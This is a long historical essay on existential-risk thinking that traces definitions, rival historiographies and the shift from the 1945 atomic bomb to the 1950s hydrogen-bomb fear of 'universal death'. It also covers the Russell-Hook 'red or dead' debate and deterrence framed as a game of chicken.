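# A history of existential-risk thinking, from the hydrogen bomb to artificial intelligence

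## What existential risk means, and how its history has been told

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or that it will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Since about 2002, researchers in a small academic field called Existential Risk Studies have treated such dangers as one class. People feared human extinction before the field existed, but two centuries ago nearly everyone in the West would have said that humanity could not die out. The belief that humanity might soon kill itself became widespread only in the 1950s, because of the hydrogen bomb.

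### Extinction, catastrophe and lost potential

Human extinction means that no people are left. A large asteroid could cause it by darkening the sky for years, so that crops failed on every continent. A global catastrophe does great harm worldwide but leaves a chance of recovery, and how much harm qualifies is a matter of convention. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites two very different thresholds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people when the world population was under two billion, so it meets only the first threshold.

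In the 2002 paper that gave "existential risk" its standard meaning, Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers disasters that leave survivors. If civilisation collapsed and could never be rebuilt, people might live on in scattered villages for a million years, but this would still be an existential catastrophe, because nearly everything humanity might have gone on to do would be lost.

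The first half of Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life and doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men*, the human population falls to 35, and a new human species descends from the survivors. Our species is extinct in that story, but by Bostrom's definition this need not be an existential catastrophe, as long as the new species does well. The wording was deliberate. Bostrom wrote as a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and a transhumanist may hope that our species has successors.

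Critics attack the word "potential" because somebody has to say what humanity's potential is. *Democratising Risk* calls the field's original outlook "techno-utopian" and objects that it builds moral values into what looks like risk analysis. Others have tried to repair the definition. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by two of its own researchers, Beard and Torres (2024) describe Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord's 2015 proposal to define an existential risk as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. For example, a world tyranny might look certain to last forever but, by luck, fall after two centuries. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition can include it because humanity's prospects collapsed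 when the tyranny took hold.

The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann instead argues that extinction is bad because of the harm to the people alive when it happens. On that view, a disaster that kills everyone is only somewhat worse than one that kills most people, whereas it is far worse if what matters is the lost future. Much of the later argument over which dangers deserve attention reflects this disagreement.

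### Two pictures of danger

People have also differed over how the end would come. In the Cold War picture, which can be called confrontation, either of two armed opponents can destroy everyone. Someone decides to give an order, and the destruction is complete within hours. Safety then depends on the few people who could give that order and on whatever deters or restrains them.

The other picture is ecological entanglement, in which human survival depends on living systems that people can damage without meaning to and without noticing for years. The ozone hole is the standard example. Traces of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that nobody made as weapons, turned out to be thinning the layer of the atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. Deterrence could not have prevented this harm, because no enemy was involved and no single decision caused it.

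A nuclear war can be seen as a sudden catastrophe or a slower one, depending on which of its effects one considers. The political theorist Dan Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack make this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* (2024), where they contrast the immediate effects of launching nuclear weapons with nuclear winter, the cooling and darkness that soot from burning cities would cause. Nuclear winter would kill through failed harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war, by a chain of effects that is hard to predict. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think that AI resembles nuclear winter more than the immediate destruction, and that comparing it to a sudden nuclear war revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race, in which only survival and total destruction seem to count.

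### Before the bomb

Until about 1800, most naturalists denied that any species could die out. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* (2021), medieval scholars took fossils for "jokes of nature", stones that imitated animals, and when the English naturalist John Ray saw that some matched no known creature, he supposed that the creature still lived in an unexplored part of the world. Even a scholar who accepted that the mammoth was extinct could exempt humans, since most believed that people stood apart from nature. Religion ruled out human extinction more firmly. Christians expected the world to end, but they believed that humanity, being made up of immortal souls, would outlast it in heaven or hell. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes taught some 2,500 years ago that floods wipe out all human life, but that it always comes back. There was also no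 accepted mechanism for human extinction. Writers imagined comets, plagues and a falling moon, with little evidence for any of them.

The French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that species can die out by identifying large bones from Siberia and North America as those of mammoths and mastodons, animals that no longer existed. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) placed people among the other animals, which meant that they could die out too. Meanwhile, Christianity was losing influence among the educated classes. The second law of thermodynamics, developed in the 1850s, provided a mechanism for human extinction. Usable energy runs down, so the sun must eventually burn out and the earth freeze. H. G. Wells brought this idea to a wide public in *The Time Machine* (1895), whose traveller finds a cold and almost lifeless planet. Scientists now thought extinction was certain in the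 long run, but tens of millions of years away and impossible to prevent. Until the 1980s, they also believed that natural disasters were always local, so they did not expect nature to end humanity any sooner.

### Four ways of telling the story

Historians agree on most of these facts but disagree about which ones matter. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in what they accept as evidence.

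Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, begins with the Enlightenment. In *X-Risk* (2020), he rejects the common suggestion that worry about extinction is a secular version of religious prophecy. An apocalypse is a judgement that someone intends, it has a meaning, and conscious life usually continues somewhere afterwards. Extinction has no meaning, and the universe carries on without us. To think clearly about extinction, people first had to stop believing that goodness is built into the cosmos and cannot run out. As late as the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. Someone who believed the universe was full of life could see the end of humanity as a local loss.

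In Moynihan's account, geology and the fossil record ended that confidence, and probability theory gave people a way to reason about what might come next. Thomas Bayes's rule, published in the 1760s, let them put a number on their uncertainty about an event with few or no precedents. Past frequencies cannot provide such a number for human extinction, because humanity has never died out.

The evidence for this history is texts in which somebody grasps the idea, and Moynihan has good examples. The Italian writer Giacomo Leopardi imagined a world after people in which the rivers are not tired of flowing. Henri de Saint-Simon predicted that the earth would dry out and the human species would end with it. Lord Byron wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet, which is notable because it makes survival depend on human effort. In *The end of the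 world*, published in The Conversation, Moynihan connects such passages to the present by presenting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom founded in 2005, as an offshoot of the Enlightenment project.

The texts show that people could have the thought, but they are much weaker evidence of how many did. A resemblance between Byron's ideas and a modern institute's is also weak evidence that one led to the other. Tyler Harper criticises the book more strongly in *Elites Against Extinction*, a 2021 review in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Harper finds it "wildly Panglossian", a tale of reason triumphant that shares Silicon Valley's technological optimism, and calls Moynihan the institute's "informal in-house historian". Moynihan is affiliated with the institute, but that does not make his readings of Leopardi or Kant wrong. It is more relevant to the book's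 overall story, in which earlier thinkers stumble towards a view that the institute's researchers now hold. Moynihan openly says that he looked for cases of clear progress in the history of ideas, in reaction to teachers who distrusted any claim of such progress.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the field's founders, would discount much of Moynihan's evidence, such as a comet in a poem, because hardly anyone at the time took such scenarios seriously. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) divides the history into "existential moods", long periods in which a culture shares a general sense of how vulnerable humanity is. A mood changes abruptly when scientists establish a new way for everyone to die and people's wider beliefs let them accept the possibility.

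Torres describes four such breaks in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023). The second law of thermodynamics and the decline of religion caused the first. Torres traces the second to a single hydrogen-bomb test in the mid-1950s, a claim that needs a closer look. The third followed the discovery that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, which ended the belief that natural disasters are always local. The fourth produced the present mood, in which people expect the 21st century to be more dangerous than the 20th.

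The scheme requires two kinds of evidence: that the relevant scientists accepted the mechanism, and that public statements changed soon afterwards. This standard is stricter than Moynihan's, and it can be checked. The asteroid case meets it well. Researchers proposed the impact in 1980, and many palaeontologists resisted the idea until the crater was identified in Mexico about ten years later. By 1993 the NASA scientist David Morrison was warning that a comet could cause human extinction. The present mood, which Torres characterizes as an expectation that the worst is still to come, fits less well, because no single discovery explains it in the way that the crater explains the fear of asteroids. Climate change and AI both contribute to it, and scientists had written about each of them decades earlier.

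Some histories trace the moods of a whole culture, but Beard and Torres ask only when existential risk became a research field. They date it to 2002, when Bostrom's paper brought together threats that earlier writers had mostly studied one at a time. The paper also shifted the emphasis from the deaths a catastrophe would cause to the future that would be lost. Beard and Torres place the physicists who campaigned against the bomb, the ecologists and the novelists in the field's "prehistory".

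Beard and Torres then sort the field's work into three waves. Transhumanists led the first. They hoped for an immense future of enhanced people spread across the galaxy, and they feared whatever might prevent it, including the technologies that were supposed to bring it about. They studied one hazard at a time, tracing the steps from cause to disaster to find where the chain could be broken. The second wave came after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It brought money, new research centres and a habit of putting numbers on beliefs. Its members judged causes by how important, neglected and tractable each problem was, so the most likely disaster did not necessarily rank first.

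Third-wave researchers, many of them from environmental science, disaster studies and public policy, doubt that one can understand a catastrophe from its trigger alone. After a giant volcanic eruption, for example, people would die because harvests failed under a dimmed sun, and how many died would depend on how the world grows, stores and shares its food. A small shock might do as much damage to a society that was already fragile. These researchers also tend to drop the aim of maximising future value, and often the precise definitions that went with it.

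Beard and Torres base this scheme on the field's own papers, comparing how authors define their terms, which values motivate them, how they classify risks and which methods they use. This makes it the easiest of the four histories to test, but also the narrowest, since it hardly covers fears that never entered the field's literature. They do not claim that the waves are schools of thought or that a later wave replaced an earlier one, and many people have worked in more than one.

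Zimmer wants to connect what Beard and Torres separate. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's profile, *Dan Zimmer*, summarizes his thesis. Political debate about human self-destruction began with the fallout crisis of the 1950s, when radioactive dust from hydrogen-bomb tests spread around the world. In the 1980s people recast that debate around ecological dangers such as global warming and nuclear winter. In the early 2000s the study of existential risk took formal shape in response to worries about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

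Zimmer's evidence is that the same concepts, and sometimes the same people, moved from one threat to the next. *Kainos Anthropos* (2022) works backwards from the word "Anthropocene", the proposed name for an age in which people alter the whole planet, to the scientists who studied the planet as one system in the 1980s. It then turns to the ecologists who had brought systems thinking into their own subject in the 1960s, and ends in the 1950s, when thinking about the prospect of "universal death" came together with cybernetics, the study of how organisms and machines keep themselves going by processing information. In *A New Political Compass* (2025), Zimmer adds that some heirs of cybernetics focused on complex systems and others on information. When the environmental crises of the 1960s and 1970s arrived, the systems camp called for limits to growth. The information camp concluded that life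 would have to outgrow its biology and leave the earth, and transhumanism came out of that camp.

Beard and Torres treat the founders' transhumanism as the field's starting point, while Zimmer sees it as partly a product of the ecological crisis. If Zimmer is right, the field could have had transhumanist founders and still have older nuclear and ecological origins. But an account this broad could fit almost any founder. It would be weakened if the people who wrote about superintelligence around 2000 turned out to have taken their problems from computing and science fiction and made no real use of the nuclear and ecological literature. Zimmer's doctoral dissertation covers the passage from fallout to ecology. Zimmer's later research at Stanford took up the step from ecology to superintelligence, which is the step most needed to explain the focus on AI.

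## How the hydrogen bomb made extinction a public fear, 1945 to 1955

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. Most people who wrote about the danger afterwards feared for civilisation, expecting the next war to flatten the cities and leave survivors in the countryside. Nine years later, millions of people heard on the radio that another war might leave no survivors. The United States had developed the hydrogen bomb in the meantime, and in March 1954 radioactive dust from one of its tests, Castle Bravo, had poisoned people far outside the area that the testers had thought dangerous.

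### A war with survivors

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell's writing illustrates the change, because he described the worst case both before and after it. He was writing his first article about the bomb three days after Hiroshima when he heard about Nagasaki. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) told the readers of a Glasgow newspaper that "either we shall all perish" or humanity would have to acquire some common sense. Despite that phrase, he expected some people to survive a war with atomic bombs on both sides. The war would wipe out every large city, laboratory and seat of government, and the survivors would form small farming communities "living on local produce, as they did in the Dark Ages", presumably without the skill and resources to make more atomic bombs.

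His remedies make sense only if people survive. He wanted an international authority alone to control uranium and the bomb. Because he doubted that Washington or Moscow would agree, he also considered having the United States use its temporary monopoly to disarm everyone else, even at the cost of "one or two wars". Failing that, he hoped that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace, which suggests he did not think that war might kill everybody.

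Others pictured the same thing. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) quotes an army lieutenant who told an Ohio newspaper in 1946 that soldiers would be using spears in "the war after the next war". Ignorance of the bomb doesn't explain this, since 98% of Americans had heard of it by August 1946, according to a 1940s article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Eberhart, 2020). In 1951 Gallup asked Americans how safe they would feel in their own community during an atomic war. Half said unsafe and 42% said safe. The share who felt unsafe was 56% in larger cities and 44% in rural areas. Many people evidently thought that living far from a target would give them some protection.

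### Why Bravo was so much larger than planned

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons. These split more nuclei, and the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, in which light nuclei join to form heavier ones. Both processes turn a little mass into energy. According to a 1950 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reprinted, splitting uranium converts 0.1 per cent of the mass, while fusing four hydrogen nuclei into helium converts 0.7 per cent.

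The hydrogen bomb removed the fission bomb's limit on size. A fission bomb can hold only so much fuel, because above a certain critical mass the chain reaction starts by itself. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers can add far more of it. It burns only under extreme heat and pressure, so they use a fission bomb as the trigger. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, was roughly 3,300 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

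Bravo's fusion fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which breaks up when a neutron hits it and produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would do nothing. But the very fast neutrons that fusion releases break up lithium-7 too, which makes more tritium and leaves a neutron free to strike something else. So the bomb contained much more usable fuel than its designers realized, and the extra neutrons also split more of the uranium packed around it. The designers had expected about 6 megatons, the energy of six million tons of TNT. The explosion released about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

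The uranium also made Bravo produce an unusual amount of radioactive fallout, because a large part of the bomb's energy came from this final round of fission. Fission leaves intensely radioactive fragments and produces far more lasting radioactivity than fusion.

### How the fallout spread

The bomb exploded close to the surface of a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive (2024). As the cloud cooled, radioactive fragments of the bomb stuck to the debris. The coarser particles fell within hours as white flakes over about 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. In *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. American forces had to evacuate three atolls. No other American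 nuclear test did as much immediate harm to civilians.

The flakes also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23 that was outside the official danger zone. The men were ill by the evening, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. People in Japan called the dust "ashes of death", and the government had tons of contaminated fish destroyed. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the bombs, played down the damage and kept the composition of the fallout secret because it feared revealing how the bomb worked. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, hinted in private that the boat was a "Red spy outfit".

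The finest particles travelled much further. Dust from a Hiroshima-sized bomb mostly stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out within days or weeks. An explosion of several megatons drives dust into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it can circle the earth for months or years before coming down thinly almost everywhere. Scientists detected traces of Bravo's fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe.

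The tuna contained traces of fallout, not lethal doses. Concluding from this that a war could kill everyone meant assuming that it would involve a great many hydrogen bombs and guessing how their fallout would add up, which nobody had measured. Local fallout was alarming enough without this extrapolation. American civil defence officials explained in 1955 that people living a few miles from a likely target had once been able to think themselves safe, but that the tests had shown deadly fallout travelling nearly 200 miles. The country dwellers who had told Gallup in 1951 that they felt safe now had much less reason to feel that way.

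### "Universal death"

On 23 December 1954, straight after the nine o'clock news, Russell spoke on BBC radio to an audience of six or seven million. The BBC had wanted to broadcast his talk alongside others by a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister, to give the views of three generations. It gave way after Russell replied that he planned a solemn appeal to humanity to turn back from "universal suicide", and that this could not be part of a stunt.

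In the broadcast *Man's Peril*, Russell (1954) called the destruction of great cities "one of the minor disasters". If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, he said, the world might recover in a few centuries. That had been roughly his worst case in 1945. His worst case now was that "if many H-bombs are used there will be universal death", sudden for a lucky few and slow for the rest. The Spectator's *Television and Radio* (1954) column described the talk as "infinitely more disturbing than 1984".

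The new worst case changed his politics too. He had once hoped to exploit the American nuclear monopoly, but it was gone, and he no longer believed in a useful victory. Since fallout would also kill people in neutral countries, he argued, their governments had a selfish reason to step in. He compared the two superpowers to duellists who each want to call off the fight but can't say so without looking like cowards, so their friends have to propose the settlement. He suggested that neutral states appoint a commission of experts to report on the effects of a hydrogen-bomb war, and then ask every great power whether it agreed with the findings.

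Russell told listeners that the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race. The authorities he quoted were two retired air force commanders and Lord Adrian, a physiologist who specialised in nerves. Adrian had warned that repeated explosions might produce "a degree of general radio-activity which no one can tolerate or escape". According to the editors' notes to Russell's text, Russell also had a milder statement by the nuclear physicist Otto Frisch, who knew more about the subject. Frisch said that fallout from many bombs might become "harmful to living organisms", but Russell didn't use his statement. He also didn't mention that both air force men thought the hydrogen bomb might help to keep the peace.

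Russell also claimed that a bomb 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was now possible. The physicist Ralph Lapp had pointed out in May that returns diminish above about 2,500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Russell did say that none of his experts regarded the worst as certain. When he reworked the talk into a manifesto the following year, he lowered the figure to 2,500 and changed "quite likely" to "might possibly", but he kept the phrase "universal death".

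### Was 1954 the turning point?

Torres argues that there were almost no references to human extinction before Bravo, and that soon afterwards they were everywhere. Russell's two texts fit this account very well, but some earlier evidence does not.

The oldest case comes from the bomb project itself, where in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the surrounding air hot enough to start that reaction, and the energy released then heated the next layer of air, the burning could spread around the planet. Physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would supply with the energy that such hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were greater at every temperature the air could reach, so the burning would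 die out. A Los Alamos report of 1946 set out the full argument but recommended further work.

*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes this as apparently the first scientific concern that nuclear weapons might end humanity, and says that scientists quickly dismissed it. The concern wasn't entirely secret. In his August 1945 article, Russell mentioned a wartime fear that the bomb might destroy "the whole planet", but as a difficulty the scientists had already overcome. So a few people had worried about extinction twelve years before Bravo, but the calculation had reassured them.

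In January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, a decision that the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) treated as an emergency. That February Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the atomic bomb project, described a hydrogen bomb with cobalt added to it. Neutrons from the explosion would turn the cobalt into cobalt-60, a radioactive form that loses half its strength in a little over five years. It decays slowly enough for the wind to carry it around the world before it fades, but fast enough to give off intense radiation. Szilard was warning that weapon designers would soon be able to end human life on earth, not proposing that anyone build the bomb. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built one. Still, the idea of worldwide death from hydrogen bomb fallout was public four years before the Castle Bravo test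 of 1954.

In a 1950 Gallup poll, 19% of Americans said that another world war would mean "an end to mankind". Some of them may have meant the end of civilised life, and agreeing with a pollster doesn't show that they worried about it much. Even so, nearly one adult in five is far more than "almost no one". The press was also covering the hydrogen bomb, and *The Hell Bomb* (Laurence, 1950) explained it to general readers. But a Science News headline from the same month as Szilard's warning, *Bomb Threat to Civilization* (1950), still expressed the fear of 1945, that the bomb threatened civilisation.

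Torres's date is therefore convincing as the moment when extinction became a normal subject of public argument. It is less convincing as the first time that people regarded human self-annihilation as a real possibility, which Torres also claims. Bravo supplied a believable mechanism. The atmosphere could catch fire only if the physicists' calculation was wrong, and a cobalt bomb could kill everyone only if somebody built a weapon that would kill its owner too. But Bravo's fallout came from the kind of bomb that both superpowers intended to stockpile, and it had already killed a man on a boat that was supposed to be safe. Asking Gallup's question again after 1954 would be the obvious way to measure the effect on the public, but Torres's essay cites no such poll and relies on published writing.

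Torres thinks that Russell's fear of extinction was reasonable given the science of the day but overblown, since the most recent studies suggest that even an all-out thermonuclear war would leave some people alive. Torres guesses that people who now warn of extinction by AI are making the same mistake. The comparison is weak, because the properties of fallout that made it less deadly than Russell feared have no bearing on what an AI system could do. The case does show that support from eminent people can't substitute for missing measurements.

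### What the scientists built

Many of the people who made the atomic bomb tried to influence its use before anyone outside the project knew it existed. In June 1945, seven scientists from the project's Chicago laboratory sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report, which opposed a surprise attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. Russell (1961) recalled that many of their colleagues wanted the government to announce the bomb publicly, explode it in a desert, and then hand control of nuclear energy to an international authority. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard that never got through the chain of command to Truman.

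After private advice failed, the scientists turned to the public. In December 1945, members of the Chicago group published the first issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Many of them also helped set up a federation of atomic scientists in Washington to lobby politicians. According to Beard and Bronson, the Bulletin's founders believed that politicians behave responsibly only under public pressure, and that education was the best way to create it. Their efforts rested on the view, which later risk researchers largely adopted, that those who create a dangerous technology are the first to understand it and so owe everyone else a warning.

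In 1947 Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew a cover for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists showing a clock at seven minutes to midnight. The Doomsday Clock was only a design until 1949, when the editor moved the hands to three minutes after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. From then on, each setting was a comment on the state of the world. In 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices, the Bulletin set the Clock at two minutes, the closest to midnight it came that century. That was a year before the Bravo test, so the specialists' alarm had peaked before the public's. Beard and Torres note that the Bulletin moved the Clock closer still in 2020, to 100 seconds.

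The Clock has been copied and quoted for decades because anyone can understand it at a glance, but it is nearly useless as a measurement. It has no formula, a minute doesn't correspond to any probability, and midnight can mean either the fall of civilisation or the death of everyone, a distinction central to Russell's two texts. Later researchers still wanted one simple public signal of danger, but many also tried to attach percentages to it.

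The third model for later work came out of Russell's broadcast. The broadcast brought him what he called an avalanche of letters, including one from the physicist Max Born, and he then wrote to Albert Einstein to propose a joint statement by eminent scientists. In April 1955, Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced that Einstein had died. Russell assumed the plan was over, but at his hotel he found a letter in which Einstein agreed to sign. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto appeared in July with eleven signatures, most of them from Nobel laureates. One signatory was Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes genetic mutations, which meant that fallout might also harm future generations. Lord Adrian, whose warning Russell had read out on the air, refused to sign, which Russell called his "most personal disappointment".

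The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started in 1957 and named after the Canadian village where the first one met. Rotblat had worked on the atomic bomb and left before it was finished. According to Humanists UK, Russell had already suggested in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords that Western and Soviet scientists meet to prepare the way for international control. The peers applauded but agreed that the danger was a matter for their grandchildren's generation.

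Pugwash gave scientists from the two blocs a way to talk when their governments barely did. Beard and Bronson credit it with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It's hard to say how much difference this work made. Bravo had already caused worldwide outrage and pressure for a test ban (National Security Archive, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, 2014), and governments had their own reasons to sign. Bronson was also head of the Bulletin when the chapter came out, so the chapter is partly the movement's own account of its work.

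Beard and Bronson draw on this period to advise today's researchers to repeat their central message, model extreme scenarios, control the pace of dangerous research and publish its findings. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto became a template for short statements whose signatures matter as much as their argument. Those statements share its weakness, which is that Russell chose which men to quote when he told his listeners that "the men who know most are most gloomy".

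## The choice between survival and total destruction, 1955 to 1963

In 1955 the Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked whether humanity would give up war or put an end to itself. It left out outcomes in between, such as a war that killed a great many people but not everyone. Much of the argument about nuclear weapons over the next eight years took the same all-or-nothing form. This framing led some people to conclude that the West should disarm even if the Soviet Union did not, and others to conclude that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with complete destruction.

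Writers and diplomats described a choice between survival and destruction before the hydrogen bomb existed. Two days after Hiroshima, the French writer Albert Camus told newspaper readers that humanity had to choose between hell and reason, according to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), a study of how philosophers responded to the bomb. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it was choosing "between the quick and the dead". This was a figure of speech, since no country then had enough bombs to kill everyone, but readers could take it literally when an editorial called *The Quick and the Dead* revived Baruch's phrase about ten years later.

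### Change or perish

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, thought the bomb had permanently changed the human condition. In a 1956 essay he divided history into three periods: at first, all people were mortal; after the death camps, all people were exterminable; and after the bomb, humanity as a whole was killable. Scrapping every bomb would not restore the old condition, because people would still know how to build one.

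Anders's main claim was that a psychological "Promethean gap" had opened between what people can do and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Most people would recoil from killing a handful of others, yet the idea of killing a hundred thousand hardly moves them. He thought modern work made this worse, because someone who makes one part of a bomb does an ordinary job with no visible victim and never has to think about the whole. Anders therefore thought his contemporaries were far too calm. He called the period an "Age of Inability to Fear", and his advice was "Frighten thy neighbour as thyself."

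He also denied that the bomb was a weapon in the usual sense, because a weapon is a means to an end, and a war that destroyed everything would leave nobody with ends to pursue. This argument holds only if using the bomb would destroy everything.

Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who had become one of Germany's leading philosophers, argued similarly in *The Future of Mankind* (1958) that humanity would perish unless its moral and political condition changed. He accepted that fear of retaliation might postpone a nuclear war, but he expected miscalculation or desperation to cause one eventually unless people abolished war itself. He thought that treaties alone couldn't achieve this and that individuals had to change first, beginning with a few whose example would spread.

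Jaspers weighed the danger of totalitarian rule alongside that of total war. He had lived through Nazi Germany with a Jewish wife, and he saw the same destruction of freedom in the Soviet system. He believed that a life without freedom was not truly human, so he rejected submission to a totalitarian state as a way to escape the bomb.

Bousquet objects that these philosophers never explain how frightened individuals would together bring about political change. Someone who is certain of nuclear death and can do nothing about it may become fatalistic. That seems right about fear in general, but fear of fallout did bring people into campaigns, and it came with a specific demand to stop the tests.

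### Red or dead

In 1958 Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued over Jaspers's two dangers in the *New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine of the American left. Russell wanted both sides to disarm by agreement. But he had said that if the Soviet government refused every reasonable agreement, he would favour Western nuclear disarmament, even if that meant Communist rule. He argued that tyrannies had always softened or fallen in the end, and that living people could hope to outlast this one. *Christianity Today* dismissed such views as "topflight emotionalism" that in practice served Moscow.

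Hook answered that survival is not the highest value, and that people who will do anything to stay alive will betray anyone. He also thought Russell's position defeated its own purpose, because Soviet leaders would have no reason to agree to disarm if they expected the West to give way.

In a later article, Hook (1962) attacked the hope of outlasting a tyranny. He argued that people who resisted Hitler could look to countries that were still free or still fighting him, but under a Communist world government there would be no such countries. A government with the only nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. By the disarmers' own reasoning, the region would have to obey. Hook also doubted that a war would destroy the free world, and complained of "macabre death mongering".

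Neither man did the arithmetic, but a table can show where they disagreed. It assumes that the West can either resist or disarm, and that disarming leads to Communist rule. In the table, *p* is the probability that resisting leads to all-out war, *L* is the loss if everyone dies, and the loss from Communist rule is set at 100 only for illustration.

| The West's choice | War, if the West resists (probability *p*) | No war, even if the West resists (probability 1 − *p*) |
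|---|---|---|
| Resist | Extinction: −*L* | Peace and freedom: 0 |
| Disarm | Communist rule: −100 | Communist rule: −100 |

If *p* is the chance of war and *L* is the loss from extinction, the expected loss from resisting is *p* × *L*. The loss from disarming and accepting Communist rule is 100, so resisting is the better choice whenever *p* is less than 100/*L*. If extinction is ten times as bad as Communist rule, *L* is 1,000, and the West should resist as long as the chance of war is below 10%. If *L* is a million, the chance must be below one in ten thousand. If *L* is unlimited, no chance is small enough, because even a trillionth of an unlimited loss is unlimited. The West would then have to disarm, whatever it learned about Soviet intentions.

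Blaise Pascal's wager has the same structure. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. For this reason, the sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the think tank IEET, compares the modern idea of existential risk to the wager.

The argument also fails in the same way as Pascal's. If disarming carries any chance of extinction, perhaps because two Communist powers might later fight each other, both rows contain an unlimited loss and the table can't show which choice is better. Jaspers reached a similar deadlock by treating the loss of freedom as a catastrophe of the same order. Someone who believed that *L* was unlimited would also have to accept any tyranny, however cruel, to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and few people believe they should.

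Hook's objections can all be read as changes to the table. He thought that *L* was finite, that nobody could overthrow Communist rule, which would make it much worse than Russell supposed, and that *p* depended on what the West said it would do.

### Deterrence and the game of chicken

That last objection leads to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than he could gain. The idea of an unlimited loss, which was used to argue that the West should disarm, here supports the opposite policy. If Soviet leaders believe that attacking Western Europe might get their own country destroyed, and they regard this as an unlimited loss, then by the same reasoning a large enough threat should deter them even if they think retaliation very unlikely.

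The American government came close to this position. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power", which was cheaper than matching the Soviet army. The military's first integrated plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62, followed this policy and targeted the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies and China. According to the National Security Archive's *335 Million Dead* (2019), an attack under this plan would have killed about 335 million people, and perhaps a billion or more would have died afterwards from radiation, disease and famine.

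Russell attacked this policy in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) by comparing it to "chicken", a game he attributed to reckless young drivers. Two cars speed towards each other along the middle of a road, and whoever swerves first loses face. Game theorists later wrote the game as a table. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

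| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A drives on | +1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

If A is sure that B will drive on, A should swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 1,000. So B can win by convincing A that he won't swerve. A few years later, the strategist Herman Kahn described one way to do this, which is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. This works if only one driver does it, but if both do, neither can swerve and they crash.

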